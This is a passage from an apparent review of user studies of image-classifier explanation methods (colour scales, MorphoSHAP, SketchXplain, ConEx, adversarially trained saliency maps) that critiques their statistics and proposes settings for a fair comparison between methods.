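| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues expected Cividis to narrow the gaps, but the gaps were wider with Cividis than with BWR. The study did not test why. The researchers argue that accessible design has to help people understand a map as well as perceive it. Another possible reason is that the most common kinds of colour blindness affect red and green, so BWR's blue and red may have caused little trouble. Cividis also has no white midpoint, which could make it harder to tell positive scores from negative ones. In addition, 23 of the 78 participants had low vision or another impairment that a change of colours might not help.

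It is also uncertain whether Cividis made things worse. The paper tests for differences between the two groups of participants within each colour scale, but not for differences between scales. It lists 377 people without impairments and 78 with them for every scale, but the p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are far too large for groups of that size. They would fit groups about a quarter as large, in which case the wider gaps with Cividis could easily be due to chance.

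Accuracy was so close to guessing that the experiment also couldn't show much about whether colours affect what people learn. If a map contains little that helps with a decision, a better colour scale can't improve that decision.

### Recognising shapes, sketches and concepts

Three other papers, all from 2026, each propose a new form of explanation and test whether people can recognise something from it. Each team tested its own method and chose both the task and the methods to compare it with.

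*MorphoSHAP* replaces pixels and superpixels with shapes that follow the light and dark areas of the photograph, with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. It covers different combinations of shapes with grey and scores each shape by its average effect on the class score. It can also describe a shape in words, such as "large" and "elongated", but the human study tested only its pictures.

Participants saw a heatmap beside a photograph with only the highlighted part visible. They then identified the object by choosing one of four labels or "not sure". The comparison included Grad-CAM, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, the last two of which divide credit among regions of the image.

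| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

All four methods revealed the same amount of each photograph, a control similar to the equal pixel budgets in *Eye into AI*. But that amount was always the area of MorphoSHAP's top shape, so MorphoSHAP showed one complete shape while the other methods had to use a size that may not have suited them. Grad-CAM still came first, though its lead of two percentage points is only about five of the roughly 244 answers per method. The appendix concludes that MorphoSHAP significantly improved recognition, but the test behind this claim shows only that the four methods differed.

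The paper also gives the number of participants as 43 in one place and 42 in another. It reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 images each would make 860. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, at 6.78 seconds, but decision times did not differ significantly between the methods.

SketchXplain turns the explanation into a line drawing. It uses Grad-CAM to find the parts of a face that matter for the predicted expression, places strokes along the lines there, and adjusts them until the drawing resembles the photograph and fits the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues tested the drawings on 176 people who were recruited online and had passed a screening test. The pictures appeared briefly, mostly for a sixth of a second or less, and participants then chose one of six expressions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the AI's label.

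People did worst with the Grad-CAM map on its own, and seeing it for longer did not help. They did better when the map masked the photograph, leaving the highlighted parts of the face visible. At the shortest duration, a thirtieth of a second, they recognised expressions better from SketchXplain drawings or a simple outline of the face than from the full photograph. At all longer durations, SketchXplain also helped people recall the relevant facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, better than any other display except the photograph.

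The comparison with Grad-CAM heatmaps shown without the photograph is not very informative about ordinary use, because people usually see the heatmap over the photograph. A coloured blob on a blank background can't show whether a mouth is smiling. The drawings also had an advantage, because SketchXplain uses a separate model, CLIP, to adjust them towards the predicted label. A drawing could therefore look angry for reasons unrelated to the original classifier. Participants also named the expression they saw in the picture rather than predicting how the classifier would label another face.

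The third method, ConEx, divides a heatmap into named concepts, such as "yellow beak". A language model generates candidate concepts, a segmentation program finds them in photographs, and ConEx combines their locations with LRP scores. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 participants a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked them to match it to one of five sets of examples. They chose the right set 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, both older concept methods. The study used explanations of a ResNet-50 network for five ImageNet classes.

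Participants could select up to three sets. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time with one selection, or 60% with three if any correct selection counted. Elisha and colleagues don't say how they scored multiple selections, so 72.1% is hard to judge on its own. This human test included none of the four methods, and they compared ConEx with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients only in tests without human participants. The result therefore doesn't show that people understand concepts better than ordinary heatmaps.

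### Preferences for shapes and smoother maps

Participants in the *MorphoSHAP* study recognised slightly more objects with Grad-CAM, but when they chose the best heatmaps, MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%. They had seen the whole photograph and the correct label before choosing, so they no longer needed the map to find the object. They were also told to avoid overly broad maps, which may also have counted against Grad-CAM's blur. The three shares add up to 99.9%, and the paper doesn't explain why this leaves almost nothing for PartitionSHAP, whose maps participants also saw.

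Participants rated ConEx's sets of concepts from 1 to 10, with averages of 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts matched the class. They rated only ConEx's concepts, so the ratings can't show whether they preferred these to any alternative. Zhang and colleagues did not collect satisfaction ratings for SketchXplain.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, changed the classifier but kept the same attribution method. In its study, 65 graduate students rated plain gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which trains a network to give the same answer despite tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The third had both adversarial training and a filter that blurs the patterns inside the network. The images were small photographs and pictures of clothes.

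| Training | Sufficient information (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants described the ordinary maps as noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete. The blurring mainly made the maps seem clearer and barely changed trust.

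The more trusted networks were less accurate on ordinary images. Accuracy on the small photographs fell from 90.9% with ordinary training to 80.5% with adversarial training and 80.8% with the added blurring, and accuracy on the clothes fell by about ten points. The two adversarial versions resisted deliberate changes much better, which could be a good reason to trust them, but participants could hardly judge that from a map. The study had no recognition or prediction test, so a developer who chose the clearest maps would be choosing a different classifier without knowing whether the maps helped anyone understand it.

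### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

The four methods usually come with their own displays, so a study that uses the standard pictures compares the displays along with the scores. To compare the scores themselves, researchers would need to give all four methods the same settings:

| Detail | Common setting |
|---|---|
| What the map explains | The same photograph, network and label, with either the raw score or the probability for every method |
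| Negative scores | Visible for every method, which means leaving out Grad-CAM's final cut, or hidden for every method |
| Scaling | The same rule for extreme values, with the original maximum in the caption |
| Colours | The same scale, with the same colour for zero |
| Photograph | Equally visible under every map, with an unmarked copy beside it |
| Amount shown | The same share of pixels, tested at several sizes |
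| Size of the pieces | The same grid or the same regions |

The size of the pieces is the hardest to match, because the methods work at different levels of detail. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that applying methods at different layers of a network skews any comparison, and evaluates them all at the same layers. Researchers could also divide a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of squares, each 32 pixels wide, and use that grid for every method. Grad-CAM already produces a 7 × 7 grid in many networks. Occlusion can cover one square at a time, LIME can use the 49 squares in place of superpixels, and researchers can add up the pixel scores from Integrated Gradients within each square.

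The common grid would remove the fine detail of Integrated Gradients and the outlines of LIME's superpixels, which some readers may find useful. A study could therefore show one group the maps on the common grid and another the standard maps, with LIME's segmentation settings in the caption. If Grad-CAM helped people more than Integrated Gradients in the standard display but not on the common grid, its advantage would probably come from the size and smoothness of its marks.
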